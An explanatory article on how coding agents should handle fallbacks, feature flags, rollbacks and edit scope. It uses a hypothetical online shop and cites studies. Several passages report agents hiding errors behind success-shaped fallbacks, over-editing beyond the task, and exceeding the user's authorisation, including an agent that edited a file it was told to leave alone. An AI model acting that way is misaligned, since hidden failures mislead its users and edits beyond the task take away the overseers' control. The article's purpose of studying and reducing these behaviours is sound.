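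Switching to the fallback must not depend on the part that failed. During the June 2025 outage, Google had a "red button" that could turn off the faulty part of Service Control. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25, and finished applying it everywhere after about 40. They had to send it out through systems that the outage had impaired. Sha formally requires that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple one or the switching software, and that the simple program always gets to run in time. If the shop's new calculation could use up all the memory on a machine, the program there might be unable to read the flag that turns the calculation off.

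The data that the new version writes must also suit the old one. Suppose the agent tidies up the shop's database while speeding up the calculation. The database holds a currency for each item, and the agent replaces these with one currency for each order. Turning off the flag would bring back the old calculation, but the item currencies it needs would be gone. A staged database change avoids this by spreading the work over several releases:

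1. The team adds a field for the order's currency and leaves the item currencies alone. The old code ignores the new field.
2. The program starts writing both whenever it saves an order.
3. The team fills in the new field for existing orders.
4. The team turns on the new calculation, which reads the new field. The program keeps writing both.
5. After a long enough period without problems, the program stops writing the item currencies, and later the team deletes them.

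The shop can return to the old calculation for any order at any time before step 5, but from then on it cannot do so for new orders. Step 3 would also reveal the agent's mistake, because 2% of the existing orders have no single currency to fill in.

Returning to the old behaviour is harder when other systems are involved. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) revisits the 1975 paper that named the domino effect. If several programs exchange information and each has its own way of going back, one error can force them back in turn until none has a usable earlier state left. The shop can restore its own records to their state an hour ago, but the warehouse has packed orders since then and the bank has processed payments. It is usually safer for the shop to switch new orders to the old calculation and correct the past ones individually.

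### When every replacement fails

So far the old version has been the one that works, but after an agent has changed a program many times, "the old version" could mean the one running now, the last one that passed its tests, or the original. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested which of these a system should fall back to.

In one experiment, language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that must check for permission before they act, for example before writing a file or using a customer's approval. Each program started from a correct original. In every round, a model proposed two new versions, usually to make the program need fewer resources to run. The system tested the current version and both proposals, and chose among those that passed.

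If neither proposed change passed its tests, one rule kept the current version running. This was less cautious than it sounds, because the current version had failed the same tests. It might have been accepted earlier, when the tests were less thorough. In one recorded case, a user withdrew consent after two of four requests to publish something. The current version carried out all four because it never checked whether the saved consent still applied. The competing rule restored the original program instead.

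Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on 42 programs that had already failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for every program. Both of GPT's proposals failed for six programs, and both of Sonnet's for eight. In all 14 cases, keeping the current version left an unsafe program running, and restoring the original ended the failure. That outcome follows almost directly from the set-up, because the original was correct by design. It is more informative that the choice of rule mattered for one program in seven with GPT and almost one in five with Sonnet.

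The fallback's benefit over six rounds of repair depended heavily on the model. Under the keep rule, the three weaker models that had produced the failures left 14 of the 42 programs unsafe at the end, while GPT left none and Sonnet left one. GPT's runs still used an incorrect program in 7 of 252 rounds, and Sonnet's in 13. With the original program as the fallback, no model's runs used an incorrect program in any round. Better models shorten the time a team needs a fallback, but the team still has to run something during the repair.

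After six rounds of repair, only one of the 42 programs was still unsafe when the weaker models edited the original, compared with 14 when they edited the failed version. Editing the original helped even though the system did not automatically run it during the repairs. Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder, so the result may not hold for others.

The last version that passed its tests can be a poor fallback if conditions have changed since. In another part of the study, many of the rewritten programs saved time by reusing an earlier permission check as long as a version number stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rules so that someone could lose permission without that number changing. In each of 72 program histories, they looked at the latest version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe and 15 failed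 in other ways. All 72 original programs still worked because they checked permission every time. A team should rerun the current tests on a fallback before relying on it.

Rewrites still cut running costs by 43.5% on average across 288 runs when the system could return to an earlier version, which it did only if that version passed the current checks. All of these runs ended with a correct program. A system with looser early tests and the keep rule saved 60.9%, but only 193 of its 288 runs ended with a correct program. Both figures leave out the cost of testing, which exceeded the savings when a version did little work before the next one replaced it.

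All of this assumes a correct original and correct tests, which Zhang and colleagues built into the experiment and a real company may not have. They also tried a case in which no earlier version was safe, because a new rule required a receipt for each action and no version, including the original, had been written to handle that. The best response was to fail closed, meaning to stop rather than continue in a weakened state. The model produced a working repair in the first round in 23 of 24 histories and needed two rounds in the other. Pausing avoided one round of unsafe operation, but the program did no useful work while paused. A shop that found both calculations got certain orders wrong might not need to close. It could hold those orders for a person to price and let the rest through.

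## When does a fallback do harm?

The shop's old price calculation is a good fallback because it has priced real orders for years. An agent can also write its own fallback to keep the program running when a step fails, but that fallback has no such history.

### Old behaviour and invented behaviour

Suppose the agent's new calculation gets exchange rates from an online service, while the old one reads them from the shop's database. Sometimes the service does not respond. A failed step normally raises an error, which stops the program unless other code catches it. The agent could catch the error and return to the old calculation:

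```
function order_total(order):
    try:
        return fast_total(order)
    on error:
        report "fast total failed" with the order number
        return old_total(order)
```

Or it could write something that looks just as careful:

```
function place_order(order):
    try:
        rate = exchange_rate(order)
    on error:
        rate = 1                     # a made-up default value
    try:
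        save(order, order.price * rate)
    on error:
        do nothing                   # a swallowed error
    return "Thank you for your order"
```

If code falls back to an exchange rate of 1 when the exchange-rate service is down, a customer who owes the euro equivalent of $50 pays €50. If a program ignores an error while saving an order and still shows the customer a thank-you page, the warehouse never receives the order. The page looks normal in both cases, and the tests pass unless one of them simulates an outage.

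The second piece of code contains silent fallbacks, which hide the failures that triggered them. Hiding a failure is a separate fault from inventing a result. The first piece would also be silent without its "report" line. Customers would still pay the right amount, but the team would not learn that the fast calculation had stopped working. Adding a report to the second piece would alert the team, but customers would pay wrong totals until somebody acted.

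### Do agents hide more errors than people do?

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared 955 files from GitHub pull requests labelled as an agent's work with 955 files by people, also from GitHub pull requests and chosen after excluding any with signs of AI use. Parris matched the two groups on programming language and file size, then ran a scanner that looks for code likely to conceal a failure, such as a function that returns "ok" whether or not it saved the data.

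The scanner reported 415 high-severity findings in the AI-attributed files (0.435 per file) and 231 in the human ones (0.242 per file). The AI-attributed files had more findings per file in all three languages. The ratio was largest in Python (0.293 against 0.129) and smallest in TypeScript (0.319 against 0.224).

Of the individual checks Parris lists, the one for swallowed errors shows the largest gap, with 263 failures against 185. The check for fallbacks scattered through the code was almost even, at 33 against 35. The study therefore supports the suspicion that agents swallow more errors, but gives no sign that they write more fallbacks.

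This kind of scanner detects patterns in code but cannot determine what the code is for. Ignoring an error is harmless if the program was loading a decorative image and serious if it was saving a payment, but the code can look identical in both cases. The scanner also traces errors poorly between files, and because it does not run the program, it cannot measure how often customers get a wrong result. Parris also did not match the AI-attributed and human files by what their programs do. The AI-attributed files came from 135 projects and the human ones from 279, so the habits of a few projects could affect the AI group's results more.

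Parris suggests that training causes the difference. People who rate a model's code may penalize a crash more than a wrong answer, and the model may learn to avoid crashes even when that makes its code less correct. Parris has not yet tested this hypothesis, but proposes to do so by comparing models before and after training on human feedback. The kinds of task that people give to agents could also explain part of the difference.

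OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends instructions that ban silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks" and tell the agent to pass errors on or make them visible. The instructions also tell the agent to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions, so it has to judge when an assumption has become a silent default.

Tests often don't run this kind of code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured which lines of agents' merged changes ran during the projects' tests. In Python, 81% of the 1,356 new lines in error-handling blocks never ran, compared with 63% of the lines that assign a value. The Java figure was 86%, but from only 43 lines. The shop could expose the made-up rate by requiring a test that switches off the exchange-rate service and checks the total.

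### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Even a carefully designed fallback can make an outage worse. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks and gives an outage from around 2001 as an example.

Amazon had begun to show delivery speeds beside every product on its website. The web servers looked these up in a supply chain database, which could not keep up, so the team gave each server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If a cache failed, its server fell back to querying the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down because its servers were waiting for answers. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without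 the fallback, customers would only have lost the ability to see delivery speeds.

A test that switched off one cache would have missed the problem, which appeared only when many caches failed together. Gabrielson argues that this is typical, because fallback code runs so rarely that its bugs can stay hidden for years, until it first runs in an emergency, after the engineers have forgotten how it works. Gabrielson also questions why a team would trust a fallback at all, since the team should use a better method all the time and an outage is a bad moment to switch to a worse one. Amazon prefers to make the main method more reliable instead.

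The shop can partly answer that question, because its old calculation priced every order until recently and its only drawback is that it is slower. Amazon's team, by contrast, fell back to a setup that had already proved too weak for the traffic.

But the shop could recreate Amazon's problem. Suppose it keeps enough machines to run the old calculation 1,000 times an hour, five times what the 200 mixed orders need. If the new calculation breaks for every order, all 10,000 orders an hour will go to the old one. Checkout could then stop for everyone, including customers with mixed orders, who were getting the right total before the failure.

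Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide to outages that spread through overload, gives several remedies that would fit this case. The shop could limit how many orders use the old calculation and quickly reject the rest. It could also alert someone when an unusual number of orders use the fallback, and keep a switch to turn it off. Google also recommends using emergency modes regularly to make sure they still work.

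When Amazon cannot avoid a fallback, it runs both methods continuously and may choose between their answers at random, so that both are tested. The shop could do this on a smaller scale by always sending 1% of its orders, 100 an hour, through the old calculation. That would show that the old code still works, but not that it could handle all 10,000 orders an hour.

The shop should report every use of the fallback, but a simple count is safer than a long message for each order. Gabrielson warns that writing detailed error messages can overwhelm a machine when errors suddenly become common.

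Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends falling back when a program receives new settings that look implausible, for example because half the file is missing. The program should keep its previous settings, alert someone and wait for a person to approve the new ones. This conflicts with Amazon's advice less than it seems to, because Gabrielson's objections are strongest against a fallback that has been idle for months, and the previous settings were in use a moment earlier under the same load.

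### Old code that came back to life

Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after old code started running again. No AI was involved. The SEC, the US markets regulator, traced the problem to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. While Power Peg was in use, it counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

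In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth. The system turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders in about 45 minutes, costing Knight roughly $10 million a minute.

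Knight then tried to roll back by removing the new code from the seven working servers. But the flag was still on and the earlier version still contained Power Peg, so those servers began to send runaway orders too. The earlier version had been harmless only while the flag was off. A team that rolls back code therefore has to restore the settings that went with it, and should never reuse an old flag for a new purpose.

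Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody acted on this warning because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Google advises against relying on email for this reason, and recommends either calling someone at once or adding the problem to a list of work to do. The SEC found that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the failure, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the fault, but it would have been simpler to delete Power Peg in 2003.

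### The cost of keeping two versions

Each flag doubles the number of ways a program can run, so 10 flags allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No team can test every combination once it has a few dozen flags. But most flags do not affect each other, so the shop could test the combination its customers use, then retest with each flag turned off on its own. With 10 flags, that takes 11 rounds of tests. These tests would miss a fault that appears only when two flags are off together.

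If the agent's change fixes a security flaw, turning off the flag restores the old code and the flaw with it. An automatic fallback is worse, because an attacker who can make the new code fail can exploit the flaw without touching the flag. Secure Code Warrior's *New risk category on the OWASP Top Ten* notes that attackers exploit weak error handling. After a security fix, it is safer to delete the vulnerable version and have the program stop if the new one fails.

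These problems last as long as the flag does, and teams are slow to remove flags. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced flags through the history of Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, and GitLab, a software development platform. Developers added about 35% more flags than they removed in Kubernetes and 13% more in GitLab. By August 2025, Kubernetes had 155 active flags and GitLab had 403. Half of the flags in Kubernetes lasted longer than about two years, compared with six months in GitLab.

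The usual remedy is to plan a flag's removal when adding it. Kubernetes developers note, next to a flag's definition, the release in which it should be removed. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) describes a stronger practice, in which developers prepare the change that will later delete a flag on the same day they add it, while the details are fresh.

Agents can now do much of the overdue flag cleanup. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has more than 56,000 flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the company removes stale flags. One agent looks up a flag's current value in the live system and finds the code that uses the flag. An engineer confirms which behaviour to keep. A second agent then deletes the flag and the unused code in a separate copy of the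 project, runs the tests and opens a pull request.

In a trial on 50 flags, engineers accepted 31 of the changes as they were and 14 after small revisions. The other five needed substantial help, because the agent had missed part of a long chain of function calls. Chandratre and Datar found no bugs caused by the removals. Each flag took an average of 13.8 minutes, compared with an estimated one to two hours for a person, and cost an average of $4.79. At that price, the whole backlog would cost about $8,000. The trial covered one company and one programming language, so other teams may get different results.

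The engineer's confirmation matters because the default in the code may differ from the value in use. The shop's flag is off by default in the code, but once the release is complete it is on for every customer. An agent that read only the code could keep the old calculation and delete the new one.

Deciding whether a flag is stale also takes judgement. DoorDash counts a flag as stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, unless it is on a list of exceptions. An emergency switch may go unchanged for years because nothing has gone wrong, so it belongs on that list. The shop might also want to keep its old calculation through December, when unusual orders arrive.

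### Falling back or stopping

A program should use a fallback if q × W is less than S, where q is the chance that the fallback gives a wrong answer, W is the loss from a wrong answer, and S is the loss from giving no answer. Otherwise, it should fail closed. This rule assumes that the fallback can handle the load and that someone will learn it was used. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works in three parts of the shop.

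| What fails | Possible fallback | q | W | q × W | S | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank does not answer a request to charge a card | Treat the order as paid | 30% | $60 | $18 | $2 | Stop |
| The product recommendation service | Show bestsellers | 90% | $0.01 | $0.009 | $0.05 | Fall back |
| The check on whether an employee may see customer records | Allow access | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | $5 | Stop |

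For the payment, stopping means holding the order until the shop knows whether the bank took the money. When an error occurs partway through a transaction, Secure Code Warrior recommends undoing the whole transaction and starting again. The shop can undo its own records, but it has to ask the bank what happened before it tries the card again, or the customer may pay twice. Earlier in the checkout, the rule favors a fallback if the new price calculation fails before the shop has charged anyone, because the old calculation is very likely to be right and using it costs less than losing the sale.

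Bestsellers usually differ from the personal recommendations they replace, but a poor suggestion does almost no harm. Fetching the bestsellers is the dangerous part. Amazon's fallback for displaying delivery speeds, also a minor feature, took down the website. The shop should keep a short list of bestsellers on each web server, so that showing it puts no load on other systems. If even that fails, the shop can leave the space empty.

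The access check should refuse, since one wrong answer could expose private records and most employees can wait. However, the result depends on S. In a hospital emergency, keeping a doctor out of a patient's records could do more harm than letting the wrong person in. Sometimes the program also has a better fallback than allowing everyone. If the permission service is down but the program has yesterday's list of who may see what, it can use that list. Almost everyone then keeps the right access, but an employee dismissed this morning could still get in, so the list should expire after a few hours.

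## How much do agents change beyond what was asked, and what reduces it?

A scoped edit limits damage earlier than a fallback does, because code the agent leaves alone keeps working as it did. Over-editing means changing more code than the task requires, even if the result passes its tests. If the shop's agent is asked to speed up the price calculation and also tidies the refund code, a mistake can affect refunds.

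Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, describe a function that needed a one-line correction. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to check the inputs, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. The one-line correction passes the same five tests. The researchers gave the function to 20 models. Among those whose repairs always passed, the number of lines added in a typical repair ranged from 2 to 60 across models.

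### Two ways to measure over-editing

One measure compares the agent's change with the smallest fix. It counts tokens, the units that make up code, such as names, numbers and operators. The edit distance between two versions of a function is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Zhu and colleagues divide this by the number of tokens in the longer version, then subtract the distance that the smallest fix requires:

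excess = d(agent's version, faulty version) − d(correct version, faulty version)

Suppose the shop has a 50-token function that gives free delivery on orders above $50, but should also give it on orders of exactly $50. The smallest fix changes one token, ">" to ">=", so its distance is 1/50, or 0.02. If an agent replaces 12 tokens instead, its edit has a distance of 12/50, or 0.24, which exceeds the smallest fix by 0.22.

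Developers' judgments match this. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote each one. When a majority preferred one repair, they chose the one with lower excess 95% of the time for ease of review and 97% of the time for faithfulness to the original.

The measure works only if someone knows the smallest fix in advance, and it penalises valid fixes that take a different approach. One person checked 100 working repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives and 4 were unclear.

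Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measure over-editing without a reference solution. They split a finished patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undo one block at a time and rerun the task's tests. A block is needed if the tests fail without it, and the patch's necessity is the share of its blocks that are needed. A patch with four needed blocks out of five scores 0.8.

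In the paper's example, a function that reads dates raises an error when the text is empty, but it should return nothing. A hypothetical agent submits a patch with four blocks of changes: the fix, a check on the input's type, a line that logs debugging information, and a renamed variable. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so the patch scores 0.25, or one block out of four.

### Repairing a single function

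Zhu and colleagues planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short, working Python functions, for example by changing "<" to "<=" or shifting a list index by one. They kept a function only if the change made its tests fail. Half of the functions needed a one-token fix, and none needed changes to more than two lines. The researchers then tested 50 combinations of model and settings on repairing the functions.

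When the request was simply to fix the function, the average excess was 0.195, or roughly 20 tokens more than the fix required in a function of average length (about 110 tokens). A high pass rate did not guarantee small edits. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions with an excess of 0.299, while Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91% with an excess of 0.075.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 label what the extra code did in 530 working repairs whose excess was at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the whole task again in another way, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. A repair could have several labels, and other models agreed least on the label for changed outputs.

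Unrequested changes to a function's output are probably the most dangerous kind, because other code may depend on that output. One faulty function wrote each measurement of a computer's processor on its own line in a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function collect all the measurements and write them as a single list. The tests passed, but any program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

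More reasoning did not reliably reduce excess edits. With the plain request, it reduced them slightly for most of the models compared but increased them marginally for Claude Opus 4.7. When the models were asked to preserve the code, reasoning made Grok 4.3 edit less and DeepSeek V3.2 edit more. Larger models were not consistently better either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger versions generally repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 to 0.127 between the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

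### Changing a whole project

Goel and colleagues examined larger jobs. They collected 7,660 successful solutions that 18 models produced using GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects, and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the problem. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 earlier systems all wrote larger patches than the developers, and that the median system changed 2.22 times as many lines.

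But only 21% of the extra material was program code. Tests made up 61%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. Goel and colleagues included in this total the blocks that the tests did not need and all of the agents' edits to test files. If we count only code, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developer.

Most of that code was also needed. In the average agent patch, 11% of code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

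Patches with only one code block inflate both groups' averages. They always score 1, because undoing the block removes the entire fix, and they make up half of the developers' patches. In patches with at least two code blocks, about 25% of the agents' blocks and 27% of the developers' were unneeded.

The researchers ran extra checks on 3,559 of the agents' unneeded blocks, and 89% changed what the program did. Some raised an error on inputs close to those in the tests, and others suppressed one. The remaining 11% had no effect that the checks could detect, such as a block that tests a condition the program has already tested.

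On DeepSWE, where most tasks add a feature, code made up 58% of the extra edits. About 20% of the code in the average agent patch was unneeded, almost the same as for developers. Models that solved more of these tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, so a team that picks the most capable model may have more to remove.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhu and colleagues describe over-editing as widespread, while Goel and colleagues found that most of the code agents wrote was needed. Both findings can be right because the studies differ in three ways.

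The tasks differ in how much change they justify. When the task is to fix a planted one-token bug, nearly everything the model does beyond that fix counts as excess. A real problem in a large project often requires changes in several places, and some of an agent's additions turn out to be part of the solution.

The baselines also differ. For planted bugs, the baseline is a perfect fix known in advance, while for real projects it is the change made by developers, who also write code that the tests do not need.

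The same change can be excessive by edit distance but fully necessary by the necessity score. In the free-delivery function, the 12-token rewrite has an excess of 0.22. If all 12 tokens are in neighbouring lines, they form one block, and undoing it brings back the bug, so the necessity score is a perfect 1. A needed block can contain a lot of unneeded code, which raises the edit distance but doesn't lower the necessity score.

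The two studies also have no models in common, and the project study used newer ones. Improvements in the models could explain some of the difference, but neither study can show how much.

### What the tests cannot decide

The necessity measure is only as reliable as the tests it uses. The shop's currency lookups for each item would look unneeded, because its tests include no orders with mixed currencies.

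In developers' patches, 33% of the code blocks were not needed to pass the tests, yet developers presumably wrote most of those blocks for a reason. Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check. For each block that was not needed to pass the tests, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short programs that called the changed code. The researchers ran the programs on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's fix. If the developer's fix behaved like the full patch, they counted the block as needed.

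This reversed the comparison with developers. The agents' average necessity rose from 0.887 to 0.925, but the developers' rose from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind. Twelve models now did worse than developers and none did better.

However, the stricter check favours developers because it treats the developer's fix as the standard of correct behaviour. Any block in that fix that visibly changes behaviour passes automatically. When the researchers instead counted every change in behaviour as needed, whoever wrote it, the agents scored 0.8 points higher than the developers. That version is too lenient because it counts even unwanted changes as needed.

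The ranking of agents and developers therefore depends on the rule. A firmer result is that 45% of the agents' checked blocks changed behaviour in a way that the developer's fix did not. A team would most want to find these changes, but the tests detected none of them.

Undoing one block at a time can also make needed changes look unneeded. If an agent adds the same check in two places, the tests still pass when only one is removed, so both seem safe to remove, even though removing both could break the program. The study also covers only successful patches, and agents may over-edit by a different amount when they fail.

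### Asking the agent to change less

The easiest way to reduce excess changes is to ask the model to make fewer. Zhu and colleagues added one clause to their request, telling the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with reductions in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, perhaps because a model that rewrites less has fewer chances to break something.

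The clause narrows the differences between models but doesn't eliminate them. It nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess, to 0.159, but this was still more than twice Claude Opus 4.7's excess without any request to preserve code. Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 for the plain request, 0.074 with the clause, and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The three-line limit produced slightly fewer working repairs than the clause, but no fewer than the plain request.

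Models often change more code than necessary even when told to make minimal edits. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gave nine models this instruction on programs with planted bugs and measured what share of the changed lines were necessary. No model exceeded 72%, and GPT-5.1-Codex scored 40%. On a harder set of bugs, the newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78% and 61%. Letting models run the tests and try again helped them fix more bugs, but the share of necessary lines stayed the same or fell.

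The evidence for whole projects is less encouraging. Luo and colleagues found that systems with an explicit instruction to keep patches small changed 209% more lines than developers on average, compared with 191% more for systems without one. The systems also differed in many other ways, so this does not show that the instruction is useless. The planted-bug experiment changed only the wording, so it is better evidence of cause and effect, but it tested much smaller jobs.

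A request can also say which actions are allowed. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code ordinary tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code went beyond its authority in 17.1% of cases without the statement and in none with it. A clear statement does not always prevent this, though. The Cloudflare developer's agent edited a file it had been told to leave alone.

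### Training models to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal repairs, then tested it on types of bugs that weren't in its training data. The results depended heavily on the training method.

Training the model to imitate minimal fixes worked badly. The model repaired 93% of familiar kinds of bugs but only 46% of new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 33% to 18%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many repairs and receives a score for each, worked much better. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a working one scored 0.1 minus its excess. The 12-token rewrite of the free-delivery function would score 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12, only a little better than a failure. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 would score worse than a failed one.

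After this training, the model repaired 78% of the new kinds of bug with an excess of 0.050, and its general coding score did not fall. Training on planted Python bugs also reduced the excess on real Java bugs from 0.114 to 0.060. The model was too small to fix many of the Java bugs, and its success rate on them went from 7.4% to 7.0%.

Most teams cannot retrain the model behind a commercial agent, but they could add a second model that shortens finished patches. Luo and colleagues trained one on bloated patches paired with concise versions, and applied it to the output of four systems. On average, the original patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches, while the shortened ones changed 4% more. The number of solved tasks stayed about the same or rose. The rise is partly possible because the second model can also repair incorrect patches. Simply asking Claude Sonnet 4.5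 to shorten the same patches reduced the number of tasks each system solved by 29 to 44.

### Removing unneeded code afterwards

Goel and colleagues traced where unneeded code blocks came from and found that agents wrote 83% of them as part of the fix itself. Only 4% came from debugging steps, such as temporary messages the agent forgot to delete. This is why stopping an agent as soon as its own tests passed made almost no difference to how much of its code was necessary.

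The researchers tried two other methods. In a self-audit, they showed the model its finished patch, asked it to justify every change, and removed the ones it could not justify. In automatic pruning, a program undid each block of changes in turn and left it out if the tests still passed. The program used the tests that the agent had run, either alone or with the project's existing tests. It could not use the benchmark's tests, since a real team would not have them.

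The table compares these methods with instructions and training, which act before the code is written and so cannot remove code that is needed. Their equivalent drawback would be a lower success rate.

| Remedy | Effect on over-editing | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to preserve the code | Average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 | None: success rate rose by 2.3 points | Zhu and colleagues |
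| Reinforcement learning, tested on real Java bugs | Average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 | Success rate fell by 0.4 points | Zhu and colleagues |
| Self-audit | Removed 35.5% of unneeded code blocks | Removed 3.7% of needed blocks | Goel and colleagues |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | Removed 66.5% of unneeded code blocks | Removed 13.5% of needed blocks | Goel and colleagues |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | Removed 67.3% of unneeded code blocks | Removed 10.4% of needed blocks | Goel and colleagues |

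Pruning found almost twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Even with both sets of tests, 11% of the pruned patches no longer solved their task, compared with 2% of the patches retested after a self-audit. Pruning was possible for only 2,495 patches, mostly because the others had no suitable test command that the program could rerun. Removing only the blocks that both methods selected was about as accurate as the self-audit alone and found fewer unneeded blocks.

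In the shop, pruning could delete a guard that the agent added for mixed orders if the tests pass without it. The shop would then go back to 200 wrong totals an hour. It would be safer for the pruning program to list the blocks it can remove without failing a test, and let a developer either delete each one or add the missing test.

### When a wider edit is better

A patch can be too small. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, and a second component runs them. The compiler should bundle a function call's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more, but a wrong number in its code sometimes made it leave exactly 15 unbundled. The second component then treated the first argument as the list and crashed.

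The developer fixed the compiler. An agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the first argument was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but the same flaw could still crash a similar operation. If the first argument was a list, the program continued with the wrong data and gave no error. Any enforced limit on files can block the correct fix, as a rule confining the agent to the file named in the crash report would have done here.

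In 92 tasks, the developer's fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64% of these tasks, the agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, still changed a listed function and passed the test for the crash.

Some changes also have to be made everywhere at once. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026), a study of programs that connect models to outside tools, includes a patch in which an agent raised the required version of Python. The agent updated the build instructions, the project description and two other places but missed a small file that also sets the version, so different parts of the project required different versions.

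New tests are usually welcome too, although they make a patch longer. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched. The tests the agents had added caught 68.1% of them, including 102 that the benchmark's own tests missed. The benchmark's tests caught 77.1%, and the existing tests in the same files as the agents' tests caught 45.6%. The simplest evidence that a test detects the original problem is that it fails before the fix and passes afterwards, but agents got this result in only 9% of the patches with new or edited tests.

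*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) concludes that unrelated edits reflect each tool's habits and do not indicate whether a patch is correct. It compares Codex with a tool called Kumushi on security flaws. Kumushi made unrelated edits more often, but it also fixed the underlying cause more often.

Still, a wider edit needs a reason from the task. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews an agent's plan and another criticises the review. In one example, the task was to add an option for writing tables in astropy, an astronomy library. The agent solved it in 24 lines when working alone, but with the reviewers it wrote 32 lines and failed because it also changed the code for reading tables, which nobody had requested. The review had included a question about what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic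 did not object to it. The agent then added a new reading function and removed a setting that existing code relied on.

The mruby fix and the astropy failure both included edits outside the obvious place. But mruby's compiler caused the reported crash, while nothing was wrong with how astropy read tables. A developer can ask the agent to name the fault that each wider edit corrects, and to report any other problem it finds without fixing it.

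## How can critical code be closed to agents until a developer opts in?

An agent's small edits can still be in the wrong place, and one wrong token in the code that charges customers' cards can do more harm than a hundred unneeded lines on a help page. A team can therefore make its most critical code read-only for agents until a developer opts in.

### Choosing what to close

Code is critical if a mistake in it would do serious harm, if that harm would be hard to undo, if a lot depends on the code, or if the tests would probably miss the mistake. These properties matter most when they occur together.

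Anthropic graded severity and reversibility together when it studied Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. On its scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A team can borrow this scale by imagining the worst plausible mistake in each part of its program. The shop's answers might look like this:

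| Part of the shop | Worst plausible mistake | Can the shop undo it? | What depends on it | Tests | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Customers pay twice | Only with refunds | Every order | Good, but with a simulated bank | Yes |
| Price calculation | Wrong totals | Only with refunds | Every order | No mixed orders | Yes |
| Deletion of old accounts | Loss of current accounts | Only from a backup | Orders and support | Few | Yes |
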